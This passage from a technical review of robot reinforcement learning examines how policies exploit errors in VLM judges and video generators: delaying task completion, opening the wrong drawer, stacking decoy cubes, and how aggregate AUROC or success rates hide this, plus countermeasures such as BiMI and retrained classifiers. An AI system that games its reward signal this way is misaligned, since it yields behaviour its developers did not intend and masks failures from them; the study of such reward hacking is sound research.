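The judge that did not check the order of the steps rewarded the agent for walking to the exit door before it had the key. Completing every step would still have earned the highest total reward, but most agents got stuck at the door. The judge that rewarded the character for being near a target sometimes rewarded a fall, because the character passed close enough to a target while falling.

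Huang and colleagues treat the agent that had only the exploration bonus as one whose judge misses every success. It did much better than the agents whose judges gave false positives. But the agent in the first row also had no judge and never reached the exit, so missing every success is harmless only if the agent has another way to learn. A robot policy that starts from demonstrations is an intermediate case. A judge that rewards nothing leaves it as good as it was, while false positives can make it worse.

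The paper also gives a theoretical argument. It treats the judge's reward as an estimate h(s) of V\*(s), the most reward the agent could still earn from situation s. An earlier framework, heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, splits the shortfall of a policy π into a part due to imperfect learning and a part due to the modified reward, called the bias. The bias has this upper bound:

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

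γ discounts later rewards, a smaller β makes the agent rely more on h, and Ṽ\* is the best achievable value under the modified reward. The first sum grows when h is too low along the path of the best policy π\*, and the second grows when h is too high along the path of the policy being trained. The second sum is at most zero if h is pessimistic, meaning that it never exceeds the best immediate reward plus the discounted h of the next situation. A single overestimate can break this condition, and the policy can then learn to visit situations that the judge overrates, which increases the second sum further.

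This explains how false positives could do more damage, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a larger upper bound doesn't mean a larger actual loss. Missed successes also do damage, through the first sum. The argument also assumes that one can tell from the current situation whether the agent has followed an instruction, which Huang and colleagues concede some readers may find too strong. One formula in the appendix defines h as V\* multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and under that definition h could never be too high.

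Their proposed remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), pays for each instruction at most once:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{score} \ge \hat q\} - p,\; 0\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the judge's score reaches a cut-off q̂, which the researchers set using correctly matched clips, and 0 otherwise. The second term, p, is the fraction of time steps in the previous round of training at which the judge marked this instruction as fulfilled. If it marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 40% of time steps, the reward for climbing falls to 0.6, compared with 0.99 for an instruction marked as fulfilled at 1% of time steps.

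BiMI improved the latest-frame judge's results by an average of 67%, but that judge had done worse than no judge. A fairer test compares the exploration bonus alone with the bonus plus a judge with BiMI. Adding the judge raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 55.5 to 57.7 in Minigrid, but lowered it from 19.7 to 11.0 in Crafter. One reason is that a Crafter player has to keep drinking water to survive, and BiMI gives less reward for anything the agent does often.

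### Success that never arrives

A newer VLM can fail in the same way. In the nut-assembly experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, none of the five runs ever succeeded, even though the agent could use a second policy, trained on demonstrations, at any step. The agent chose between the two policies' actions by predicting which would earn more reward, and it had learned to make those predictions from the VLM's judgments.

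Finishing the task reduced an agent's expected reward, because the VLM passed 5.3% of unfinished clips but only 0.6% of finished ones. If these rates hold during training and the VLM gives a verdict at each step of a 100-step episode, an agent that never finishes earns about 5.3 rewards on average. An agent that finishes at step 60 earns 60 × 0.053 + 40 × 0.006, or about 3.4.

The usual practice of asking for one verdict per episode removes the reward for delay but not the judge's errors. In another simulated task, where a robot moves a can into a container, the same kind of judge passed every finished clip and 26.1% of unfinished ones. For fitting a square nut on a peg, it passed 33.3% of finished clips and 1.4% of unfinished ones. If the judge were equally likely to pass any failure, the can task should have had the stronger learning signal, because the gap between the two rates was 74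 points, compared with 32 for the nut task. But training went worse on the can task. The judge tended to report success during the pick-up, so a policy could earn reward by still holding the can when the episode ended. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that these errors explain the worse training.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a real robot, using only a judge's estimates of progress as the reward. Policies reached at least 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, five with Gemini, and 24 with SOLE-R1, the researchers' own judge.

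Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress score each judge gave during an attempt with the highest true reward. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed by giving high scores when there was little progress. SOLE-R1 more often gave low scores to failed attempts, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. Taking the highest score in each attempt may exaggerate the contrast, since a noisy judge will occasionally give a high score even if the policy isn't exploiting it. When the researchers trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert recordings, policies exploited it more because it gave inflated scores to anything that looked close to the goal.

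### Opening the wrong drawer

In all of these cases, a developer who measured true success would notice the problem. Luo and colleagues found a failure that measuring true success does not reveal. Their simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the judge never sees.

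The policy was a diffusion policy, which produces a short block of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. At the end of each attempt, the judge received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The control runs started from the same policy and used the same algorithm and budget, but their reward was how far the middle drawer had really opened. The table shows changes in percentage points, measured on 512 fixed test episodes.

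| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

With Robometer as the judge, success and wrong-object failures rose by about the same amount. A developer who tracked only success would see it rise from 17% to 27% and might reasonably conclude that the judge was working.

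The difference between Robometer and true completion is unlikely to be due to chance. Every Robometer run increased wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, and no completion run increased them by more than 4.1. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only two of them separate the groups completely, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Luo and colleagues then trained three more policies with each reward on a second machine, and the groups again separated completely.

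Some of the added successes were also flawed, because the robot opened both drawers. Across all eight Robometer runs, ordinary failures fell by 20.1 points. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, while successes that also opened it rose by 5.1 and wrong-object failures rose by 10.2. With true completion as the reward, successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 10.8 points.

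The reweighting rule predicts that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes scored far above average, so training made both more common. Luo and colleagues made this comparison for Robometer only after the training runs. The rule also underestimated the effect, predicting that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points when they rose by an average of 10.2 over the eight runs. It only reweights attempts the starting policy already makes, whereas real training can also produce new ones.

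The published recipe, designed for training robots, rewarded opening the wrong drawer even more. It penalizes the policy for every time step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of 4,464 drawer attempts, this stopping rule would have ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It would also have ended the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average instead of step 295, probably because the upper drawer was already partly open. The policy would therefore have been penalized for about 59 fewer steps.

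### How a good AUROC hid the problem

Before training, Robometer was good at telling this policy's successes from its failures overall, with an AUROC of 0.850. But it was barely better than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539.

Each success–failure pair that AUROC compares contains either a wrong-object failure or some other failure, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

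$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{wrong-object failures}}{\text{all failures}}$$

The starting policy failed in 424 of its 512 test attempts, and 72 of those were wrong-object failures, so λ was 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other 352 failures was 0.914. The formula then gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.85. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

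Luo and colleagues found a similar result in another study, on a different drawer layout. Over 20,992 attempts, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so Robometer usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer above successful ones. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. As before, training on Robometer raised both success (by 8.4 points) and wrong-object failures (by 3.8 points). The starting policy had already trained against both RoboReward and Robometer, so the study is weaker evidence of what happens to a fresh policy.

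To test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, the researchers kept the videos and changed only the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer apparently detected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which one. RoboReward 8B, a judge trained by Lee and colleagues, also scored the middle drawer slightly higher when the instruction named the top one.

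### Predictions for stacking cubes

Predicting new results is more convincing evidence for a rule than fitting past ones, so Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions for a second task before training on it. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure.

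The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores for these two outcomes. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second of two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy.

| Target's position | Decoy | Mean score, target stacked | Mean score, decoy stacked | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
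|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held, each tested with three Robometer runs. In the placement where decoy stacks rose to 69%, training on true success eliminated them. Swapping the two cubes was enough to turn Robometer from a harmful judge into a useful one, and success rose to 88%. A single accuracy figure for Robometer could not have predicted both results.

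The last row is the most informative because applying the rule to the near-red decoy alone would have wrongly predicted that the policy would move towards the decoy, as in the first row. The policy made one choice of position for both decoys, and Robometer scored the red target much higher than a blue cube, so training with blue decoys taught the policy to take the cube in the first position. That position was also correct when the decoy was near-red. A developer using the rule has to know which behaviours the policy can vary separately.

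Within each placement the target was always in the same position, so a policy could succeed by going there every time. The high success rates therefore don't show that the policies learned to recognise the red cube.

### Trials on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row of the table covers 120 trials. For the trained policies, that is 40 for each of three training runs.

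| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled wrong-object failures, and each of its three runs had more of them than any run trained on true completion. The rate of these failures differed by 14.2 points between the two rewards, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The difference in success was too small to distinguish from chance, so a developer who compared only the policies' success rates would have had little reason to prefer true completion.

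These trials show that a habit learned in simulation carries over to a real robot, but they didn't test training on real camera images. That might go worse, because on videos of the starting policy's real trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes only 0.34.

### When success falls

In the drawer runs described so far, success and wrong-object failures rose together. Success fell when Luo and colleagues froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which picked one of 24 fixed patterns of starting noise. The selector could learn which patterns scored highest and use almost nothing else. It began by choosing all the patterns equally often, and after training on Robometer it had moved about as far from that even mix as it would if it used only three patterns.

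In the two GRPO runs, success fell from 22 to 8 of 128 test attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. Selectors trained on true completion succeeded in 112 attempts, so the patterns needed for success were available. Robometer's average score was 0.79 for the selectors that mostly opened the wrong drawer and 0.60 for those that mostly succeeded. Three more runs, with PPO, showed the same trend, although one began with so few successes that its decline could be chance.

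LIV, a judge that compares an embedding of the final frame with the instruction, failed in a similar way on the stacking task. With the blue decoy present, training against LIV cut success from 32% to 6% over four runs, and the robot stacked the blue cube in 69% of attempts. Policies trained on true success reached 88%, but LIV gave them lower scores than it gave the untrained policy.

Three of the experiments show how differently a rising reward can relate to true success:

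| Experiment | True success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly, VLM verdict at every step | stayed at 0% | not counted |
| Drawer, action network trained on Robometer | 17% → 27% | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, selector trained on Robometer with GRPO | 17% → 6% | 17% → 84% |

The differences come from which attempts score highest and how strongly training favours them. In the nut task, the judge rewarded unfinished attempts more often than finished ones, so training did not encourage the policy to finish. In the drawer task, most of the starting policy's attempts achieved little and scored low, so moderate training could replace them with both successes and wrong-object failures. A selector that can concentrate on the very highest scores also replaces successes. On a real robot with no independent check, all three runs would look like progress, because the judge's score rises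 in each.

These experiments don't show how common such failures are. Luo and colleagues trained the full action network on only two tasks, with one to eight runs for each reward, and both scenes contained an object that could draw the policy away from the task. In their experiments with selectors, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 training runs, but in none of the six runs that used LIV on the drawer task. The nut result comes from a single task, and the judges that Huang and colleagues tested are much weaker than current VLMs.

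It is also unclear whether success in the ordinary drawer runs would eventually fall with more training. In the study with the second layout, Luo and colleagues tested the policies after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds. Average success and wrong-object failures both rose from each test to the next, and neither had levelled off when training stopped.

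## Training in generated worlds and testing outside them

Researchers who train a policy in generated video learn how good it is only when they run it on a robot or in a physics simulator. Most published tests of this kind have had good results.

### Gains on real robots

Sharma and colleagues report the largest gain. They trained a policy on 17 tabletop tasks in generated video, with GPT-4o as the judge and no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. They then tested it on AutoEval's four tasks, none of which were used in training. AutoEval is a public site where robot arms attempt tasks and reset the scene by themselves. The table shows success rates over 50 attempts per task.

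| Task | Before | Imitating accepted rollouts | Trained in a physics simulator | Trained in generated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The sink result's rise from 2 successes in 50 to 36 is far too large to be chance. It is also surprising, because an earlier version of the same generator made a true success rate of 9% look like 50% in the test by Quevedo and colleagues. Training can still work despite such errors if real successes earn reward more often than the failures that the policy can learn to produce.

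Drawer closing did not improve, but the method exceeded 62% success in two other experiments. When Sharma and colleagues trained the starting policy in generated video that began from the test scene's first frame, success reached 100%, although the policy generally got worse at the other tasks. They also retrained the generator on about 400 real attempts from AutoEval, and further training in it brought drawer closing to 95%.

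The comparison with the physics simulator, SIMPLER, is uneven. SIMPLER contained copies of the four test scenes, which should have helped, but the starting policy completed so few tasks there that a yes-or-no reward gave GRPO almost no differences to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave the policy 1 for success and added 0.1 at each step of the rollout for each of several intermediate conditions it met, such as grasping or lifting the object. If holding an object in the air meets three conditions at every step, four steps of holding it earn 1.2, more than success does, so this policy may have had its own incentive to delay.

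The policy in the "imitating" column used the same generator. It was trained to imitate a mix of human demonstrations and rollouts that a VLM had accepted, and it gained little. Sharma and colleagues suggest that imitation is more vulnerable to both kinds of error. This is plausible, since imitation copies every accepted failure, while GRPO also pushes the policy away from rollouts the judge rejected. But GRPO also keeps producing new rollouts from the improved policy, which could explain the difference even if there were no errors.

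GPT-4o received every third frame, or about 14 frames of a 40-step rollout. The appendices include its prompt and sample rollouts, but Sharma and colleagues give no error rate for GPT-4o and no example in which it or the generator was wrong. They do warn that the VLM can hallucinate and that a policy can exploit physics the generator hallucinates.

They also trained versions of the policy with distracting objects edited into some starting images, with new instructions, or with five extra tasks. Success rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%. However, they measured it in the same generator, with a VLM as the judge, so a policy that had learned to exploit errors in the generator or the judge would also have improved on this test.

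Other groups have tested such policies on real robots. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fit a square piece over a stick with 5 mm of clearance. Jiang and colleagues used their WoVR system to train a policy to pick up a banana and a piece of bread. Wang and colleagues used their RAW-Dream system for four tasks, including stacking blocks and putting a spoon in a bowl.

| Study | Judge | Real attempts per policy | Before | After |
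|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Trained classifier | 30 | 53% | 70% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Trained classifier | 60 | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 120 | 50.0% | 71.7% |

Zhu and colleagues report only five extra successes in 30 attempts, which could be chance. Most of WoVR's gain comes from the banana task, where successes rose from 14 to 28 out of 30. The RAW-Dream result is notable because Wang and colleagues trained the generator without any attempts at the test tasks, using public robot recordings and about four hours of an operator playing with objects.

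*World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that gained 25 points on a real robot and 16 in simulation, again with a trained classifier as the judge. Its policy draws each action from a bell curve with a standard deviation of at most 1, whereas common implementations allow about 7.4. The lower limit keeps the policy's actions closer to those in the generator's training data.

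### Short tasks and long ones

Physics simulators allow larger tests. Zhu and colleagues trained policies for four simulated tasks: making coffee, stacking three blocks, assembling three pieces, and the square task. They first ran the starting policy in the simulator and used those attempts to adapt the generator and train the judge. Average success rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280.

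The trained policy also learned to recover from collisions, which its demonstrations never showed. When the square piece hit the stick, the starting policy kept pushing until time ran out, but the trained policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again. A policy that had mainly learned to fool the judge would be unlikely to do this, so the recovery is better evidence of real learning than the success rate alone.

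Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score above 0.95 for the judge on every task and conclude that it effectively limits reward hacking. In terms of counts, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of successes the judge passes, FP the number of failures it passes, and FN the number of successes it misses. The starting policy succeeds in 24.2% of attempts at the square task. If the test attempts succeeded at the same rate, a judge with an F1 of 0.95 would pass at most about 3% of failures (2.5 of every 75.8). For stacking blocks, where the policy succeeds in 46.9% of attempts, the limit is about 9%.

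These figures are good, but they describe the judge before training, and Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether they measured F1 on real or generated frames. An accurate judge also can't correct the generator's mistakes. In one example from the physical robot, the square piece got stuck on the stick, but the generated video, which was accurate up to the last frame, didn't show this. Zhu and colleagues call such cases relatively rare but give no count.

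The method did less well when Jiang and colleagues compared it with WoVR on LIBERO. Each method in the table could use 2,500 attempts in the real simulator per group of tasks. The two video-based methods used these attempts to train the generator.

| LIBERO tasks | Before | True outcomes, no generator | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| Object | 36.3% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% |
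| Goal | 48.2% | 52.1% | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Long | 13.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Average | 39.9% | 44.6% | 46.2% | 69.2% |

WMPO gained nothing on long tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its generator, whose later frames become unstable in long rollouts. That fits the theory that errors build up with length, but they ran WMPO themselves and may have tuned it less carefully than their own method. The two generators also had fairly close scores on standard measures of visual quality over 512 frames.

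A later result suggests that WoVR's generator alone doesn't explain its success on long tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a policy in the released WoVR generator with Qwen3-VL as the judge, and success on the Long tasks rose by only 3.8 points, compared with 22.1 in the original study. WoVR also starts some rollouts partway through a task and retrains its generator on the improved policy's attempts. Either of these differences, or the choice of judge, may help explain the gap.

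In the table, both video-based methods matched or beat training on true outcomes in almost every group, but the policy trained on true outcomes had very few chances to learn. Each update needed close to a thousand attempts, so 2,500 attempts allowed only two or three updates, while a generator can supply new rollouts for as long as training lasts. The comparison shows that many imperfect rewards can be more useful than a few correct ones. To measure how much harm the reward errors do, researchers would have to give the policy trained on true outcomes as many rollouts as the other policy gets in generated video, as Luo and colleagues did in their simulated drawer experiments.

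### Exploits that stay in the generated world

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinations did less damage than they had expected. They trained their generator on 30 hours of unsupervised robot play. A VLM proposed tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, based on what was on the table, and a VLA attempted them. This produced many slips, collisions and missed grasps, which are rare in demonstrations. For comparison, they trained a second generator on six hours of human demonstrations, and its most common error was to show success where the real robot had failed.

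They then used reinforcement learning to improve policies that had started from ten or fewer demonstrations. The original policy stayed frozen, and a small network learned to choose the random numbers from which it produces its actions. The judge was a model trained on a few demonstrations to predict progress, and the reward at each step was the change in its prediction:

$$r_t = \hat{p}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{p}(s_t)$$

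Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first. The policy therefore can't earn more by undoing and repeating its work, and an exploit has to end in a frame where the task looks more complete than it is. Yin and colleagues also tried VLM judges, but false verdicts often destabilised training.

In the generator trained on play, this raised real success by up to 65% over the starting policy. The tests covered two tasks, with 20 real attempts for each version of a policy. The gains were smaller in the generator trained on demonstrations, where the policy started to exploit failures that the generator showed incorrectly, and real success fell.

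But Yin and colleagues also describe several runs in the weaker generators in which the policy partly collapsed into exploits, taking actions that made no sense on a real robot, yet still often worked well when deployed on one. They hypothesize that the policy learned some useful behavior along with behavior that applied only to situations that never arise in reality.

Whether a real robot repeats an exploit learned in a generated world depends on whether the exploit starts from a scene that can occur in reality. Suppose a generated towel folds itself halfway, and the policy learns an odd movement that finishes the fold from there. A real towel never folds itself, so the real robot never uses that movement. If the policy instead learns to close its gripper just beside the towel because the generator shows this as a grasp, the exploit starts from an ordinary scene, and the real robot will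 repeat it.

Yin and colleagues also report the opposite effect in the appendix. When training continued for too long, policies specialised in the generator's errors, and real success fell while imagined success kept rising. This was clearest when a policy kept returning to a small set of high-scoring situations. They explain that small errors in depth or contact move the boundary between success and failure, so the attempts that succeed in generated video are not quite those that succeed in reality.

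The sources give no success rates for the exploiting runs that transferred well and don't say how many runs declined. The observations are credible because they come from people who watched the robots, but they don't show which outcome is more common. The two outcomes are compatible if policies learn useful behavior early in training and rely more on exploits later.

Wang and colleagues report one such reversal. On LIBERO's Object tasks, using a generator that had not been trained on these objects and no filter for unreliable rollouts, the success rate rose from 46.4% to 53.2% after 10 training steps, then fell to 46.0% after 20. The decline is unlikely to be test noise alone if each figure comes from 500 test attempts, as their final results do, but it comes from a single run.

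The researchers stopped training on the Object tasks at 20 steps because longer training tended to produce groups in which Qwen3-VL accepted every rollout, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. They don't say whether this happened with every generator. If it happened with this generator, the policy looked almost perfect in generated video while failing more than half of its attempts in the simulator.

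The same study used no KL penalty and at most 50 training steps for any group of tasks. Short training can replace a penalty by stopping the policy before it moves far from where it started. This may be one reason published results look better than the theory of strong optimisation would suggest.

### Which model limits the gain

RAW-Dream offers the best evidence on the roles of the generator and the judge, because Wang and colleagues changed one or the other while keeping the policy and the learning algorithm the same. They trained the basic generator on noisy attempts at 90 LIBERO tasks, none from the four groups used for testing. They improved it by adding either ten demonstrations or 500 attempts from a test group. In this table, the judge is always Qwen3-VL and the filter for unreliable rollouts is on.

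| Generator | Object | Goal | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training in video | 46.4% | 52.2% | 43.4% |
| Never saw the test tasks | 47.2% | 60.2% | 52.3% |
| Ten demonstrations added | 60.2% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| 500 attempts added | 79.8% | 63.4% | 66.0% |

Almost all of the improvement on the Object tasks depends on the generator, but a better generator hardly helps on the Goal tasks, even though the generated Goal videos also came much closer to real ones.

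The judge's accuracy explains the difference well. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on about 10,000 attempts per group in the real simulator. On Object, it recognised 91.8% of successes, and 90.6% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. On Goal, it recognised only 24.5%, and only 61.1% of the accepted attempts were real. The Object tasks thus combined a good judge with a poor generator, and the Goal tasks combined a poor judge with a better generator. In each case, the weaker model seems to have held the policy back. (The judge for Goal was the larger version of Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, so its size was not the problem.)

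Results for another judge, Robometer, fit this explanation badly. On the Goal tasks, it recognised 8.9% of successes, and only 27.5% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. If a judge accepted attempts at random, the share of real successes among them would be about the same as in the whole test set. If that share was close to the starting policy's 52.2%, Robometer was worse than random, and training on its verdicts should have made the policy worse. But success on Goal rose to 61.8% with the basic generator and to 53.2% with the improved one. Robometer may have behaved differently on generated frames, or single training runs may vary a lot. Either way, a judge's accuracy on real video isn't enough to predict how training on its verdicts will affect the policy.

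### Do the two weaknesses compound?

Wang and colleagues also combined two generators with two judges, without the filter. The better generator is the one with ten added demonstrations, and the worse one never saw the test tasks. The better judge is Qwen3-VL, and the worse one is the small classifier trained on ten demonstrations.

Average success reached 54.5% with the better generator and the better judge. Using the worse generator alone lowered it by 5.1 points, and using the worse judge alone lowered it by 14.5. Using both lowered it by 22.8 points, about 3 more than the two separate drops combined. At first sight, the two models' errors seem to make each other worse.

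The individual task groups are less consistent. The last column is the combined cost minus the sum of the separate costs, calculated before rounding.

| LIBERO tasks | Both better | Worse generator | Worse judge | Both worse | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 72.4% | 64.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | −9.6 |
| Object | 56.4% | 46.0% | 45.8% | 23.2% | +12.2 |
| Goal | 58.2% | 56.8% | 44.0% | 37.2% | +5.4 |
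| Long | 30.8% | 30.8% | 20.8% | 15.6% | +5.2 |
| Average | 54.5% | 49.4% | 40.0% | 31.7% | +3.3 |

On Spatial, the combined drop in success rate is smaller than the sum of the separate drops. Each success rate comes from 500 test attempts, so the extra drop beyond that sum has a standard error of about 4 points in each group and about 2 points when averaged across groups. The average extra drop of 3.3 points could therefore be noise. The real uncertainty is larger, because each success rate appears to come from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result.

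The positive numbers deserve to be taken a little more seriously because, in theory, independent errors in the two models should produce negative ones, at least if final success is roughly proportional to the learning signal. When the errors are independent, that signal is (g − h)(t − f), where the generator determines the first factor and the judge the second. If a worse generator halves the first factor and a worse judge halves the second, each change alone removes half the signal, but together they remove 75%, which is less than the 100% sum of the separate losses.

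That proportionality is doubtful, particularly with the classifier. On three of the four groups, training with it left the policy worse than before, even with the better generator. If the classifier rewarded failures more often than successes, its factor was negative, and a generator that blurred the difference between them should have reduced the harm. Only the Spatial result fits this, and the difference there is 1.2 points. On Object, the worse generator cut success from 45.8% to 23.2%. Those tasks involve objects missing from the generator's training data, and its videos of them were the least faithful by a standard measure. The most likely explanation is that the classifier made more harmful mistakes on the worse frames, so its errors were not independent of the generator's. But this explanation rests on one group of tasks and one weak classifier.

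### Why the classifier failed

The classifier's examples of success were eight-frame segments from the end of ten demonstrations. Its examples of failure were only early segments of the same demonstrations and segments from other tasks, so none showed a robot attempting the right task and failing. A network can separate these examples by learning what the scene looks like when an expert has finished, including the position of the arm, without checking whether the bowl is on the plate. A policy that moves the arm to the right place without the bowl could then earn a reward.

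Wang and colleagues first chose a cut-off of 0.9, which suited the ten demonstrations, the only labelled attempts they could check it on. Almost nothing in generated video scored that high, so they lowered the cut-off to 0.5 for training. The classifier also scanned the whole rollout and accepted it as soon as one segment passed, which gave every failed attempt many chances to be accepted. The lower cut-off fixed the missing rewards but probably produced more false positives.

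The blur and distortion of generated frames made the task harder, but they can't fully explain this classifier's poor results. When Wang and colleagues tested their judges on attempts from the real simulator, they left it out because its results were too low, so it seems to have been a poor judge even without blur or distortion.

Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of classifier, also with eight-frame segments and a scan of the whole rollout, and their policies improved on all four simulated tasks, so the type of network was not at fault either. They had trained their classifier on at least 128 of the policy's own attempts, including failures. A developer who wants a specialised judge that takes little compute to run therefore needs examples of their own robot's failures. Without them, a general VLM is safer.

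### What final success rates leave out

Testing a policy outside the generated world shows whether it improved. If it didn't, the test doesn't show whether the policy exploited errors in the generator or in the judge. Suppose failures earned a reward 47.5% of the time during training. The generator may have shown half of the failures as successes, with a judge that accepts 90% of the successes it sees and 5% of the failures (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475). Or the generator may have shown every outcome correctly, with a judge that accepted 47.5% of failures. The trained policy could have the same success rate in either case, but the developer would need a better generator in the first case and a better judge in the second.

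Success rates can also hide a rise in wrong-object failures, as they did in the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues. The same could have happened in any of the four real-robot studies compared above, because none of them counts the failures that remained after training by type. For example, Sharma and colleagues show the starting policy picking up the wrong cup and the trained policies picking up the right one, but these are single examples. Their real-robot tests also used tasks absent from training, so an exploit that worked only in the training scenes would not have appeared in the results.

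When researchers stop training also matters. Yin and colleagues recommend using real attempts to decide when to stop, which is sensible for getting a good policy, but the reported result then leaves out any later decline. Jiang and colleagues instead trained until performance in the generator levelled off, so their 69.2% on LIBERO is stronger evidence that the policy was not about to collapse.

Researchers could use the LIBERO simulator to check directly which error a policy had exploited. They could replay the actions from rewarded rollouts in the last steps of training, then have people watch the generated videos of the rollouts that failed in the simulator. For the Object tasks on which true success fell from 53% back to 46%, this would show whether the policy had found convincing hallucinations or frames that Qwen3-VL misclassified.

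## Trials of countermeasures

The simplest countermeasures change how the judge's verdict is converted into a reward. Guo and colleagues raised the cut-off for accepting an attempt, and BiMI gives smaller rewards for instructions that the judge marks as fulfilled too often. Neither change makes the judge better at distinguishing failures from successes. Other researchers have tried to correct the judge, the generator, or the rewards the two produce together.

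### Showing the judge what the policy does

If a classifier is trained before the policy, its training data doesn't include the attempts the policy will later produce. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), addressed this by retraining the classifier throughout the policy's training. The user supplies examples of the desired outcome, such as photographs of a finished task. In each round, the classifier learns to distinguish the policy's results from these examples, and the policy then trains on the classifier's new outputs. If the policy finds an image that fools the classifier, that image becomes an example of failure in the next round.

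The obvious problem is that the policy's real successes become examples of failure too. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of images from both sources, and a certain image makes up a share q of the user's examples and a share u of the policy's. The classifier's best output is then q/(q + u). An exploit that never appears in the user's examples gets 0, but a real success gets only 1/2 once the policy produces it as often as the user did. Fu and colleagues correct for this by giving the classifier the form

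$$D = \frac{p}{p + \pi}$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to its own action. The policy's reward depends on p alone, which in theory doesn't fall as the policy improves.

The classifier still learns what success looks like only from the user's examples, and it usually needs around 50,000 images, according to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The paper reduces that number by having the robot ask a person for labels. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the person the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last request. The person says whether it shows success, and the labeled image joins the training data. One training run needs only 25 to 75 labels, which cover about 0.1% of the images.

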